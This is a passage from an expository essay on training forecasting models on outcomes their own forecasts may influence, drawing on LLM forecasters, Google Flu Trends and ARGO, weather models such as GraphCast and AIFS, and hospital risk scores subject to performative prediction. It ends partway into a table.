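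The rule is hard to follow because it conflicts with the precautions against memory. To make sure that a model doesn't remember an event, researchers prefer events from after its release, as Paleka and colleagues recommend. But once a model is released, people can ask it for forecasts and act on them. GLM-4.5-Air was public from 28 July 2025, and Ye and colleagues trained it on questions from August 2025 onwards. The trained forecaster did not exist then, but anybody could have consulted the underlying model. Its answers are unlikely to have changed many of the 1,028 events, but this would need checking for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

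Events between the end of a model's training data and its release avoid both problems, since the model neither remembers them nor could have affected them. Chandak and colleagues used mostly such events. They trained Qwen3 models, which seemed to know little about 2024, and used no events after April 2025, when Alibaba released them. Paleka and colleagues show that this interval between data and release has been getting shorter.

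A forecast can influence an event when somebody who can affect the event reads it. One of FutureWorld's example questions is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85 degrees on a certain day, and publishing a forecast could not change the temperature. Another is which words Google will use in its next earnings call, with "Gemini Live" and "TikTok" among the options. Google's executives could read a published forecast and choose their words accordingly.

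Trading spreads forecasts even when nobody publishes them, because trades made with real money move prices that other people and models read. When Afifi and colleagues let their models see the market price, every model's forecast moved towards the crowd's. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* includes only simulated trades on Polymarket, which move no real prices. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) lists trading with real money among the things that nobody had yet tried with the OpenForecaster model. Even with real trades, a price changes an outcome only if it reaches someone who can affect the event, such as a depositor who sees the odds that her bank will fail and withdraws her savings.

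An earlier version of the same model can also influence the events it is trained on. FutureWorld is the clearest case of a model learning from events that its own previous version had forecast. The system stored each evening's forecasts for training, so judging by the described design, they worked like withheld predictions, which nobody sees or acts on before the event. If a company published those forecasts every evening, with no other change, the system would become online training, in which a deployed predictor is updated on outcomes as they arrive. The next day's update would then reward the model for the effects of readers acting on its forecast, as in the example of the company whose profit followed its own published forecast.

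Training only on events from before a new model's release does not remove this problem, because the company's previous model was probably in use at the time. Keeping outcomes out of the weights does not remove it either if the company chooses between candidate models by how well they forecast recent events, because consequence-invariant training also covers the choice of a successor. The company can instead leave out questions on which the older model's forecasts reached people who could act on them, and keep questions like the one about Dallas. None of the experiments required any other kind of question. A developer can get 52,000 usable questions from old news for about $3,000, so it can afford to discard many of them.

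## Google Flu Trends and weather models: recent outcomes the forecast hardly affects

A developer training a general forecaster can choose among thousands of past questions, but a service that estimates one quantity every week has less choice. If the relation between its inputs and that quantity drifts, the outcomes that show the new relation are recent values of the quantity, from weeks when the service was already publishing estimates. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was such a service. It estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Its mistakes were easy to see because an official figure followed each estimate within weeks.

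### Estimating doctor visits from searches

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on the percentage of visits that involve flu-like symptoms, and publishes the result one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, cut that delay to about a day by using Google searches. Their model was

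logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε,

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of Google searches that relate to flu, ε is the error, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). The outcome is P, and Q is the only input. If β₁ is 1, a doubling of flu searches raises an estimate of 2% to about 3.9%, whatever made people search.

To find flu-related searches, a program ranked the 50 million most common American searches by how well each one alone tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions. Adding together the top 45 gave the best fit, and all of them had some connection with flu, such as its complications or remedies. Of the next 55, 19 were unrelated to flu, including some about high school basketball, which is played in flu season.

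Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the final equation to 1,152 data points, from 128 weeks in each of the nine regions. Its estimates for 42 later weeks, which they had set aside, had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

### The 2009 pandemic and the revision

In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States, and Google Flu Trends barely detected it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured the size of the first wave by adding up each week's excess over the usual level. The total was 10.3 percentage points in the official figures and 0.3 in Google's.

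In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study by Google and the CDC, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) traced much of the error to the choice of searches. Searches about complications and their symptoms, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up 48% of the model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than expected from the number of doctor visits. People may also use different words when they catch flu in spring.

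Google released a revised model in September 2009, fitted to the old data plus the official figures from the end of March to mid-September. It used about 160 searches, and those about flu symptoms made up 69% of the search volume, up from 8% in the original model. In the first wave, the revised model's correlation with the official figures was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original, but it had been trained on that wave. The second wave, from August to December, is a fairer test because most of it came after the training data. The revised model's typical error in that wave was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the original.

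Correlation is a poor measure here anyway. Olson and colleagues, using slightly different weeks, found that the original model's estimates explained 91% of the variation in the national figures during the first wave but were about thirty times too small.

The revised model was trained on outcomes from after deployment, which published estimates could in principle have changed. In this case the estimates can hardly have done so, because from May to August the original model showed flu below its normal level, which would not have sent anyone to the doctor.

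### Too high for two years

The revised model's best-known failure came in the winter of 2012–13. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives Google's own account of it. The paper includes estimates of what the same model would have produced if Google had refitted it to data up to 2012. It also includes estimates from the elastic net, a different regression method that gives each search its own weight and keeps the weights small.

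| Week starting | Official figure | Google Flu Trends | Same model, refitted | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

The largest error in any earlier week had been 1.13 percentage points, but flu was less common in those weeks. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) measured errors as a proportion of the official figure and found that the overestimates had started earlier. The estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, and it was too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

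By January 2013 the model was more than three years old. Cook and colleagues had described yearly updates, but according to Copeland and colleagues Google skipped them because the 2009 model was doing well. Updates would have helped, but not enough. Refitting the model to data up to 2012 would have reduced the error in the week of 13 January from 6.0 points to 3.7, while the elastic net would have reduced it to 1.3. The elastic net had some advantage in this comparison, because Google's engineers tried it after they knew how the season had gone.

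### Three explanations for the errors

Copeland and colleagues attributed the error to news coverage of flu that winter, which they think led worried people who were not ill to search for it. The system already removed sudden spikes in searching, which usually last three to seven days, but not a rise that lasted a whole season. News coverage is a hidden context that can be measured without visit counts, and Google's 2013 repair used a measure of it to give affected searches less weight.

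However, we cannot tell from the amount of news coverage how many extra searches it causes. Lazer and colleagues doubt that news caused the errors, because the scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had not produced similar ones. Google fitted the 2009 model to data from both periods, so its accuracy there is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, a model fitted to those scares would have predicted only a small effect from the 2013 headlines. If news was the cause, the official counts for that winter were probably the only way to measure its effect.

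The second explanation is that Google changed its search service, which Lazer and colleagues think was at least partly responsible. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could lead people to make more flu searches without any more of them being ill. Google knew the dates of these changes and could have measured their effect without any medical data. If it had shown the new suggestions to half its users and they made 20% more flu searches than the other half, it could have scaled down the search counts in the model to match. Nobody outside Google could check this explanation properly, because they couldn't run such a test and Google never published its list of search terms.

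The third explanation is that some search terms had never been related to flu. If one search in 100,000 rose and fell with flu by coincidence, 50 million candidates would include 500 of them, eleven times as many as the model used. The relation the model learned was then wrong from the start, so this is not mapping drift. Testing on the 42 weeks set aside could not reveal the error, because a search that merely follows the winter also does well in the next winter.

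Common sense is enough to remove some of these search terms, such as those about basketball, without data on doctor visits. But searches for bronchitis looked sensible until a flu outbreak in spring showed how unreliable they were. Overfitting explains the missed pandemic better than it explains the later overestimates, because the revised model that produced them had trained on an outbreak outside the usual season.

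### Using the official counts as inputs

Under all three explanations, the errors follow a pattern that a forecaster can use without knowing which explanation is right. If the estimate was far too high two weeks ago, it is probably still too high. Google's estimate for the week of 20 January 2013 was 9.41%. By then the official figure for the week of 6 January was available, and Google's estimate for that week had been 5.78 points above it. Subtracting 5.78 from 9.41% gives 3.63%, which is 0.6 points from the official figure instead of 5.2. The same correction works less well for the week of 13 January, giving 6.59% when the official figure was 4.52%, because the error was still growing.

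Lazer and colleagues tested a more careful version on the 2013–14 season, after Google's repair. The repaired service was still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the official one. Its average error was 0.211 points, hardly better than the 0.233 of a model that used only past official figures and the time of year. Combining Google's estimates with past official figures, the time of year and Google's own recent errors reduced the average error to 0.085. With only thirty weeks of national data, the national improvement could have been luck, but the improvement across the regions was statistically significant.

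Yang, Santillana and Kou built the same idea into a complete model called ARGO. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015), they define it as

yₜ = μ + Σ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ,ₜ + εₜ,

where yₜ is the logit of the official percentage for week t. The first sum runs over the official figures for the previous 52 weeks, and the second runs over the logarithms of the search volumes for 100 terms in the current week. The weights are α and β, and μ is a constant.

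Every week ARGO recalculates the weights from the most recent 104 weeks. It must estimate 153 numbers from only 104 data points, so ordinary regression would not give a unique answer. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. On average ARGO kept 14 of the 100 search terms. The candidates for 2009 included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", but ARGO often gave such terms no weight. When Yang and colleagues drew up a new list using official figures up to May 2010, which covered the pandemic, most of its terms were about flu.

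They tested the method on past data, using only official figures up to the week before each estimate. The table shows typical errors (root mean square) divided by those of a method that simply repeats the previous week's official figure. A value above 1 means a larger error than that method's.

| Method | 2009 pandemic | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2014–15 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.77 | 3.02 | 4.45 | 0.70 | 2.22 |
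| Last three official figures | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Google Flu Trends and last three official figures | 0.58 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ARGO | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The CDC often revises its figures after publishing them, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the figures available at the time and found that the results barely changed.

Google eventually adopted part of this approach. According to Medical Economics, it rebuilt Flu Trends to include CDC data, and the 2014–15 season was the service's best in the table. It was only one season, and ARGO still did better. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

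### An input and a training signal are different

ARGO uses each official figure both as an input and as a training signal. In a simplified version, this week's estimate is half of last week's official figure plus an amount that depends on searches. If last week's figure rises by 1 point, this week's estimate rises by 0.5 points. The weight of one half hasn't changed, so the model is using the figure only as an input, as the railway's predictor did with its running count of delays. If the developer then changes the weight to 0.6 because it fits recent figures better, those figures have become a training signal.

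ARGO is refitted on a moving window. Once the CDC has published the figure for a week, ARGO uses it as an input to its estimates for the next 52 weeks. For about two years, that figure is also one of the 104 targets that ARGO's weights are fitted to.

Refitting visibly mattered at two points. ARGO underestimated the first week of the pandemic because the past official figures were low, and a week later it had moved some weight from those figures to searches. In the winter of 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four, and again the correction came from changed weights. But Yang and colleagues did not test a version of ARGO with frozen weights and up-to-date inputs. Each week they also refitted the simpler models that used official figures, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the inputs rather than the refitting.

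Subtracting the last known error, which is a fixed rule, removed nearly nine tenths of the error in the week of 20 January 2013. This suggests that recent outcomes can correct much of a model's error when they are used only as inputs. A developer could learn a better rule of this kind from figures for 2003 to 2008 alone, before Google had published any estimates. The model would then need new outcomes as inputs every week, but it would not have to be retrained on them. How well such a rule handles a large change in how people search depends on whether the old data contains a similar change.

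### Could the estimates have changed doctor visits?

A published flu estimate can plausibly affect the official figure. Someone with a cough who would otherwise have stayed at home may go to the doctor after reading that flu is rampant. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with fairly mild illness sought care more readily during the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, and Olson and colleagues warn that public worry can bias official counts. Estimates could also reduce visits. Ginsberg and colleagues hoped that an early warning would help health officials provide extra vaccine, which would prevent some cases.

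No study appears to have measured the effect of Google's estimates on visits, but Copeland and colleagues found that publicity affected the model's inputs. When the service launched, the *New York Times* printed one of the searches it used, and traffic for that search rose immediately. The extra searches change Q in the equation without changing P, so they make the estimate wrong without affecting the outcome label.

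Google's estimate probably had no large effect on people's decisions to see a doctor in the winter of 2012–13. Between the weeks of 23 December and 13 January, the estimate rose from 7.90% to 10.56%, while the official figure fell from 6.07% to 4.52%. If people had been basing those decisions mainly on the estimate, the official figure should have risen. It might have fallen further without the estimate, so a small effect is possible.

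Suppose that each point of overestimate added 0.05 points to the official figure. Google's error of 6 points would then have raised that figure by 0.3 points, or about 7%. ARGO's typical error of about 0.2 points would have added 0.01 points. An accurate estimate can still influence people by telling them something they didn't know. But people also learn about flu from newspapers, doctors and ill relatives, and most people who see a doctor with flu go because they feel very ill.

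Using outcomes only as inputs would not remove such influence. Suppose 3.6% of visits would be for flu-like illness if nobody published an estimate, and publishing one adds a tenth of the published figure to that percentage. A service that simply repeats last week's official figure would publish 3.6%, then 3.96%, and would settle at 4.0%. Its estimates would raise visits, and the higher visits would raise its estimates, even though nobody had trained it. Consequence-invariant training forbids adjusting weights in a way that rewards an estimate for its effect on visits, and no such adjustment happens here.

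If the effect on visits mattered, the service could withhold its estimates in some randomly chosen regions, as the railway could on some days. Comparing official figures from those regions with figures from elsewhere would also measure the effect, provided that news of the published estimates didn't reach them. Hospital forecasts are a harder case, because doctors use them to decide on treatment.

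### Weather models

Forecasts don't affect the weather, so weather models are a useful test of whether a predictor needs recent outcomes when it could not have influenced them.

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, was one of the first machine-learned models to beat the best conventional weather forecasts. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago, then feeds each prediction back in to forecast up to ten days ahead. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on records from 1979 to 2017 (*GraphCast*, 2022). They also trained versions on data ending in different years, from 2017 to 2020, and tested them all on the weather of 2021. The versions with newer data did better. They also had more data, but adding three years to 39 is an increase of only 8%, so recency probably accounts for much of the gain.

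Recent data helps weather models even though the laws of physics did not change between 2017 and 2021. One reason is covariate shift, since a warming climate produces conditions that were rare in the older records. Another is hidden context, because GraphCast's inputs include air temperature, wind, pressure, humidity and rain, but not sea temperature, which affects the weather above the water.

Weather models seem to lose accuracy slowly, if at all, as their training data ages. The *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025), an archive of GraphCast forecasts from the University of Texas at Austin, shows no significant trend in the error of two-day forecasts from 1980 to 2023. But the model was trained on data up to 2019, so only the last four years were new to it, and a small loss of accuracy in those years might not show up in the 44-year trend. The paper also reports that versions trained up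 to 2020 did better on recent years than versions trained only up to 2017, and advises users to consider retraining.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own machine-learned model, AIFS, operationally since 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). The first of its two training stages uses historical records from 1979 onwards. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), which adds the sea to the model, describes a second stage that uses only the years 2016 to 2022, partly to match the current climate and partly because recent observations are better and more plentiful. In that stage the model forecasts up to three days ahead, building on its own earlier forecasts, but training always compares the result with the weather that occurred.

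A weather model described in 2026 was trained on data ending in 2022. It can use data that old because every forecast starts from the latest measurements of the atmosphere, so it receives recent outcomes as inputs several times a day. Its weights need new outcomes only every few years, since the way air moves doesn't change from one season to the next. People's search habits can change that quickly, so the flu model ARGO refits its weights every week.

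Sometimes a model is retrained because the records have changed. The standard historical archive, ERA5, comes from a 2016-era version of ECMWF's physics-based forecasting system, which fills the gaps between observations on a grid of about 31 kilometres. The current system works at about 9 kilometres. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which presents a model for forecasts several weeks ahead, therefore adds recent operational records to its second training stage, so that the model is trained on the kind of data it will receive. This resembles the hospital with a new MRI scanner, since the new records describe the same atmosphere differently.

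Recent outcomes improve weather forecasts, and training on them carries no risk that a model will learn to make its forecasts come true. The closest thing to a feedback loop is that a forecasting system helps produce the weather records, so if a machine-learned model ever took over that job, its errors could end up in its training data. ECMWF could detect this by checking the records against thermometers and weather balloons, whose readings do not depend on the forecast.

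## Hospital risk scores: predictions that change the outcomes used for updating

Unlike a weather forecast, a hospital risk score is meant to change the outcomes it predicts. It uses a patient's age, pulse, test results and other records to estimate her chance of dying, suffering kidney failure or needing intensive care within some period. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software alerts a doctor, who may act early enough to prevent the event. If the doctor succeeds, the hospital's records show a patient who looked dangerously ill and then recovered, and the next version of the score is trained on those records.

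### Why hospitals update their scores

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes how populations age, treatments and preventive measures improve, and ways of measuring and recording the same condition change. It argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. *Validation is not enough* (2026) adds that a score in routine use depends on workflows, documentation habits and computer systems that also keep changing.

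If a laboratory starts reporting a blood value in new units, a programmer can convert it back without any data on patient outcomes. But when a new drug makes an infection less deadly, the same measurements correspond to a lower risk of death, and the hospital has to estimate how much lower from patient deaths unless a published trial shows it.

The damage can be sudden or gradual. The first wave of Covid-19 changed the pattern of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one hospital temporarily turned its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration produced more false positives over time, and its positive predictive value, the share of alerts followed by the predicted event, fell.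 The same review cites a long-running study of kidney-injury prediction in which updating improved performance. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022), Feng, Phillips and colleagues recommend that hospitals continually monitor and update such models.

A falling positive predictive value is hard to interpret, though, because it can fall when the patients change or when doctors act on the alerts. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients would deteriorate without intervention, and the score flags 80 of them along with 90 of the others. Then 80 of 170 alerts are right, or 47%. If healthier patients start to arrive and only 50 in 1,000 would deteriorate, the score flags 40 of them along with 95 others, and the figure falls to 30%. If the patients stay the same but doctors prevent half of the 80 from deteriorating, the figure falls to 40 of 170, or 24%, even though the score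 flags the same patients as before.

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) makes this argument for clinical models in general. The more a model and the treatment it triggers improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting it may not be the best response.

### Retraining on treated patients

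Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive with the same recorded inputs, and 40% of them will have a bad outcome without early treatment. The score alerts doctors when the predicted risk is 30% or more. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and treatment halves the risk. At the end of each year, the hospital refits the score to that year's records.

| Year | Forecast | Alert | Bad outcomes | Forecast after refitting |
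|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | yes | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | no | 400 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 200 | 20% |

Every label in the table is recent and correct. In year 1, 20% of these patients did have a bad outcome. But the hospital uses the forecast to decide whom to treat, so it needs the risk without treatment, which the year's records do not contain. Using the recorded rate instead is the same mistake the railway made when it sent its extra staff home.

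Keeping the old records reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the hospital starts with 1,000 untreated patients and refits the score to all its records each year, its average predicted risk falls from 40% to 30% and then to 26.7%, and the alerts stop. The next year's 400 bad outcomes bring the average back to 30%, and the alerts return. From then on, every second year goes without alerts.

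As in the railway example, the records don't show why outcomes improved. The untreated risk may still be 40%, with early treatment halving it. In that case, switching the alerts off would double the bad outcomes. Alternatively, better general care may have cut the untreated risk to 20%, with early treatment adding nothing. Switching the alerts off would then avoid 1,000 unnecessary treatments.

### Performative prediction

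The general name for this is performative prediction, meaning a prediction that influences the outcome it is about. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, credit the term to Perdomo and colleagues and separate shifts that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from shifts that the model causes. The central definition is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

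Here θ is the model's weights, z is one patient's record with its outcome, and ℓ is the model's error on that record. D(θ) is the distribution of records that results when people use the model. The expected error, called the performative risk, therefore depends on θ through both the model's error on each record and the distribution of records. Ordinary training treats that distribution as fixed. A hospital that refits every year picks the θ with the lowest error on the records collected while last year's model was in use.

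Whether repeated refitting settles depends on how sharply doctors respond to the forecast. Suppose that, instead of using a threshold, they treat a share of patients equal to the forecast, q, so that the risk is 0.4 − 0.2q. A forecast of 40% leads to a risk of 32%, refitting the forecast to 32% leads to a risk of 33.6%, and the sequence settles at 33.3%. Each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the risk by only a fifth of a point, so the gap between forecast and risk shrinks fivefold every round. With a threshold, the response jumps and the forecasts never settle. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley et al., 2020) uses a causal model to show that repeated updating can either converge on a score that predicts its own effect or oscillate.

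The settled forecast of 33.3% matches the results, but it lies between the risk without treatment (40%) and the risk with it (20%), so a doctor can't tell from it how much treatment would reduce the risk.

A developer who understood this might try to minimise the performative risk directly, but in the example that would mean overstating patients' risk. The lowest expected squared error comes from a forecast of 35.7%, although only 32.9% of patients then have a bad outcome. Overstating the risk gets more patients treated, and outcomes are easier to predict at a 20% risk than at a 40% risk. The error falls only slightly, from 0.2222 to 0.2214, but minimising it rewards influencing patients' treatment. Yearly refitting has no such reward, and its problem is that it treats one risk as if it were another. A reward for influence matters more in advertising, where systems learn continually from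 people's reactions to what they show.

### Errors that come true

In the examples so far, the forecast prevents the event. A forecast of death can also help cause the death, and retraining on that outcome then makes the error permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Patients with a predicted survival below 10% don't get it. That group includes people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, whose survival may get worse without the treatment. If ECMO improves, the hospital won't see the benefit for these patients, because none of them receives it.

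Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of such patients would now survive with ECMO and 5% without it. A model trained on older cases predicts 8%, so the hospital withholds the treatment, 5% survive, and refitting lowers the forecast to 5%. The forecast doesn't oscillate in a way that would alert anyone, and the model looks well calibrated throughout. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) make this point in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

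*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that clinicians who follow an imperfect model change the outcomes in future data. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam and colleagues, 2022) simulated the harmful form of this, "error amplification", in which wrong predictions come true. For example, a model wrongly rates a patient as terminally ill, and she dies after doctors move her to palliative care. The paper explicitly excludes deaths that a correct alert prevents, which it treats as a different problem needing different methods.

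A simulation study used the records of about 31,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care admissions, to predict death within 48 hours. In each simulated year of use, patients the model wrongly flagged were recorded as having died, and the researchers updated the model on those records and tested it on the next year's. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a large neural network got much worse and logistic regression only a little, since a more flexible model can fit the wrongly recorded deaths more closely. Raising the alert threshold, which cut the false-alarm rate from 19% to 9%, also gave better results in the long run.

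Most of these simulations assume the worst case, in which every patient the model wrongly flags dies because care is withdrawn. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway and the model flags 20% of the other 900, it causes 180 more deaths, which make up 64% of all recorded deaths. No hospital withdraws care that automatically, and the damage was much smaller when only some of the wrongly flagged patients died.

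One result conflicts with the usual advice about drift. When the model kept all its old data, update frequency made no significant difference. When it learned only from a sliding window of recent data, frequent updates made the damage worse, because labels influenced by its predictions soon filled the window. A sliding window is a standard remedy for mapping drift, so a hospital worried about new treatments would use one, while a hospital worried about its own influence would keep all its data.

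### How large the effect is

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, modelled the other case, in which correct alerts save patients. They used the records of about 130,000 patients from MIMIC-IV and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They divided each data set into ten periods, trained a model on one period, simulated using it in the next, and changed some recorded deaths to survivals before retraining. They varied the effective intervention rate, which is the share of correct alerts that prevent the event, from 5% to 75%.

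Even at 5%, one retraining lowered the model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity, the share of survivors who get no alert, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The losses levelled off after two or three rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. The peer-reviewed version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

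These losses are surprisingly large. If the model flags 90% of the patients who would die and 5% of those alerts prevent the death, only about one death in 22 is relabeled as a survival. Some of the loss may come from a second assumption, that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated safe die of neglect.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) starts from CHARTwatch, a system that has predicted which patients will deteriorate on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. For 100 consecutive alerts, the researchers surveyed the clinicians and reviewed the charts. The clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to take further action, such as ordering tests or starting treatment, when they agreed with an alert.

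The best estimate of CHARTwatch's effective intervention rate was about 10%. When the researchers simulated retraining with values based on their observations, influenced labels lowered AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, although the losses added up over time. Vaid and colleagues found a far larger loss at half the intervention rate. The smaller estimate is probably the better guide for a hospital like this one because it is based on measurements of how doctors behaved.

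However, the failure in the worked example may not show up in AUC. If the other patients on the ward have a risk of 5%, the model still ranks everybody correctly after refitting lowers the high-risk group's forecast from 40% to 20%. Its AUC doesn't change, but the alerts stop. A small loss of AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining is safe, and the hospital should also check how many alerts the new version would send.

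Models that diagnose an existing condition mostly avoid this problem because, as Vaid and colleagues explain, treatment cannot change a past diagnosis. Treating a patient after a scan, for example, does not change whether the scan showed a fracture. But one model can change the labels that another trains on. In the Mount Sinai data, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed a kidney injury within 72 hours, so a kidney alert that worked half the time changed 185 of the labels used to train a later mortality model. That model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54 before anyone had used it on a patient.

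### Leaving out the affected patients

The simplest response is to drop from the data the patients whom the score may have affected. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, removing every patient the model had flagged worked better than the other remedies they compared. On a credit-risk data set, more elaborate methods of finding the corrupted labels did no better than chance.

Dropping all flagged patients selects on the inputs, because the score is calculated from the inputs, so P(Y|X) is unchanged among the remaining patients. But the hospital then gets no new labels for the patients it most needs to know about. If a new infection makes flagged patients more likely to die, the retrained score will not reflect it.

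CHARTwatch's developers tried dropping only the alerted patients who had no bad outcome, since an alert might have saved them, and report that this may help. But this selects patients by their outcome. In the worked example, it would remove the 800 treated patients who did well and keep the 200 who did badly, so the year's records would show a risk of 100%. Older records would dilute this effect, and the model might still rank patients better, but its forecasts would be too high.

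*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving influenced outcomes less weight instead of removing them. Suppose the outcome occurred in 40% of 1,000 earlier, untreated patients and 20% of 1,000 treated patients. If each treated patient counts half as much, the refitted forecast is 33%. This is closer to the untreated risk of 40% than the 30% that equal weights give, but it is still too low. The article presents this as only a partial solution and notes that it leaves the model less data to learn from.

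### Recording treatment as an input

A better way to use data from treated patients is to record who received the treatment and predict two risks for each new patient, one with it and one without. In the worked example, the model would forecast 20% with treatment and 40% without. The alert depends on the risk without treatment. New labels from treated patients update only the risk with treatment, so the alerts continue. Lenert and colleagues recommend this approach. It also gives doctors the difference between the two risks, which they need to know.

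Estimating patients' risk without treatment from hospital records requires several assumptions. The most demanding is that the records contain everything that affects both who gets treated and how they do. Suppose 2,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look frail to an experienced doctor. Without treatment, the frail patients' risk is 60% and the others' is 20%, and treatment halves both. Doctors treat 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others. The average risk is then 28% among untreated patients and 26% among treated ones. An estimate based on these records would put the risk without treatment at 28%, when it is actually 40% across all 2,000 patients, and would make treatment appear to have almost no effect.

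| Group | Frail patients | Other patients | Bad outcomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 at 30% | 200 at 10% | 260 of 1,000 | 26% |
| Untreated | 200 at 60% | 800 at 20% | 280 of 1,000 | 28% |

The treatment cuts the risk from 40% to 20%, but in these records it seems to cut it only from 28% to 26%. A model trained on the records would give 28% as the untreated risk and stop the alerts, just as the naive refitting did. Recording frailty would fix this, but the hospital first has to realise that its doctors are reacting to frailty.

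The hospital also needs recent patients of each kind both with and without the treatment. If doctors treat everyone the score flags, the 40% estimate of risk without treatment will permanently rest on old records. The hospital could still update the estimate by assuming that the treatment continues to halve the risk. Under that assumption, if the rate among treated patients falls from 20% to 12.5%, the untreated risk is now 25%, below the alert threshold. The hospital can then detect the drift from outcomes the score influenced, as long as the assumption is right, which a trial could check.

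Finally, the hospital has to know what the treatment was. After a CHARTwatch alert, a doctor may review the chart, order tests, start a drug, call a specialist or discuss with the patient how much care she wants. If nurses also watch a flagged patient more closely, the records don't capture that effect of the alert. Recording only whether doctors acted on a prediction does not help much. When Vaid and colleagues added a column for this, the retrained models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. Their simulation defines an effective intervention as one that prevents the death, so the column may have nearly revealed the outcome.

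Adam and colleagues consider modelling the interventions impractical. Vaid disagrees, at least about the first step. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* he asks health systems to start tracking patients affected by predictions. Tracking is useful even to a hospital with no plan for a two-risk model, because without those records it cannot later reconstruct which outcomes its score changed.

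### Leaving some patients unscored

The other remedy is to collect labels that the score has not influenced. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose that a hospital set aside a group of patients whose care the score does not guide, and update the score using their data. The software can still calculate scores for these patients as long as nobody sees the scores, as with the withheld predictions in some designs for AI oracles.

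Suppose a hospital has 2,000 high-risk patients a year and picks 200 of them at random to go unscored. If 40% of the 200 have a bad outcome, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. With alerts, 20% would have had a bad outcome, so leaving them unscored leads to about 40 extra bad outcomes.

A smaller group harms fewer patients but makes a worse decision more likely. For example, the hospital might plan to stop the alerts next year if the estimate is below 30%. If the estimate falls below 30% by chance, 2,000 patients will go without alerts and there will be 400 extra bad outcomes.

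| Unscored patients | Standard error | Extra bad outcomes this year | Chance of wrongly stopping alerts | Expected bad outcomes from that mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
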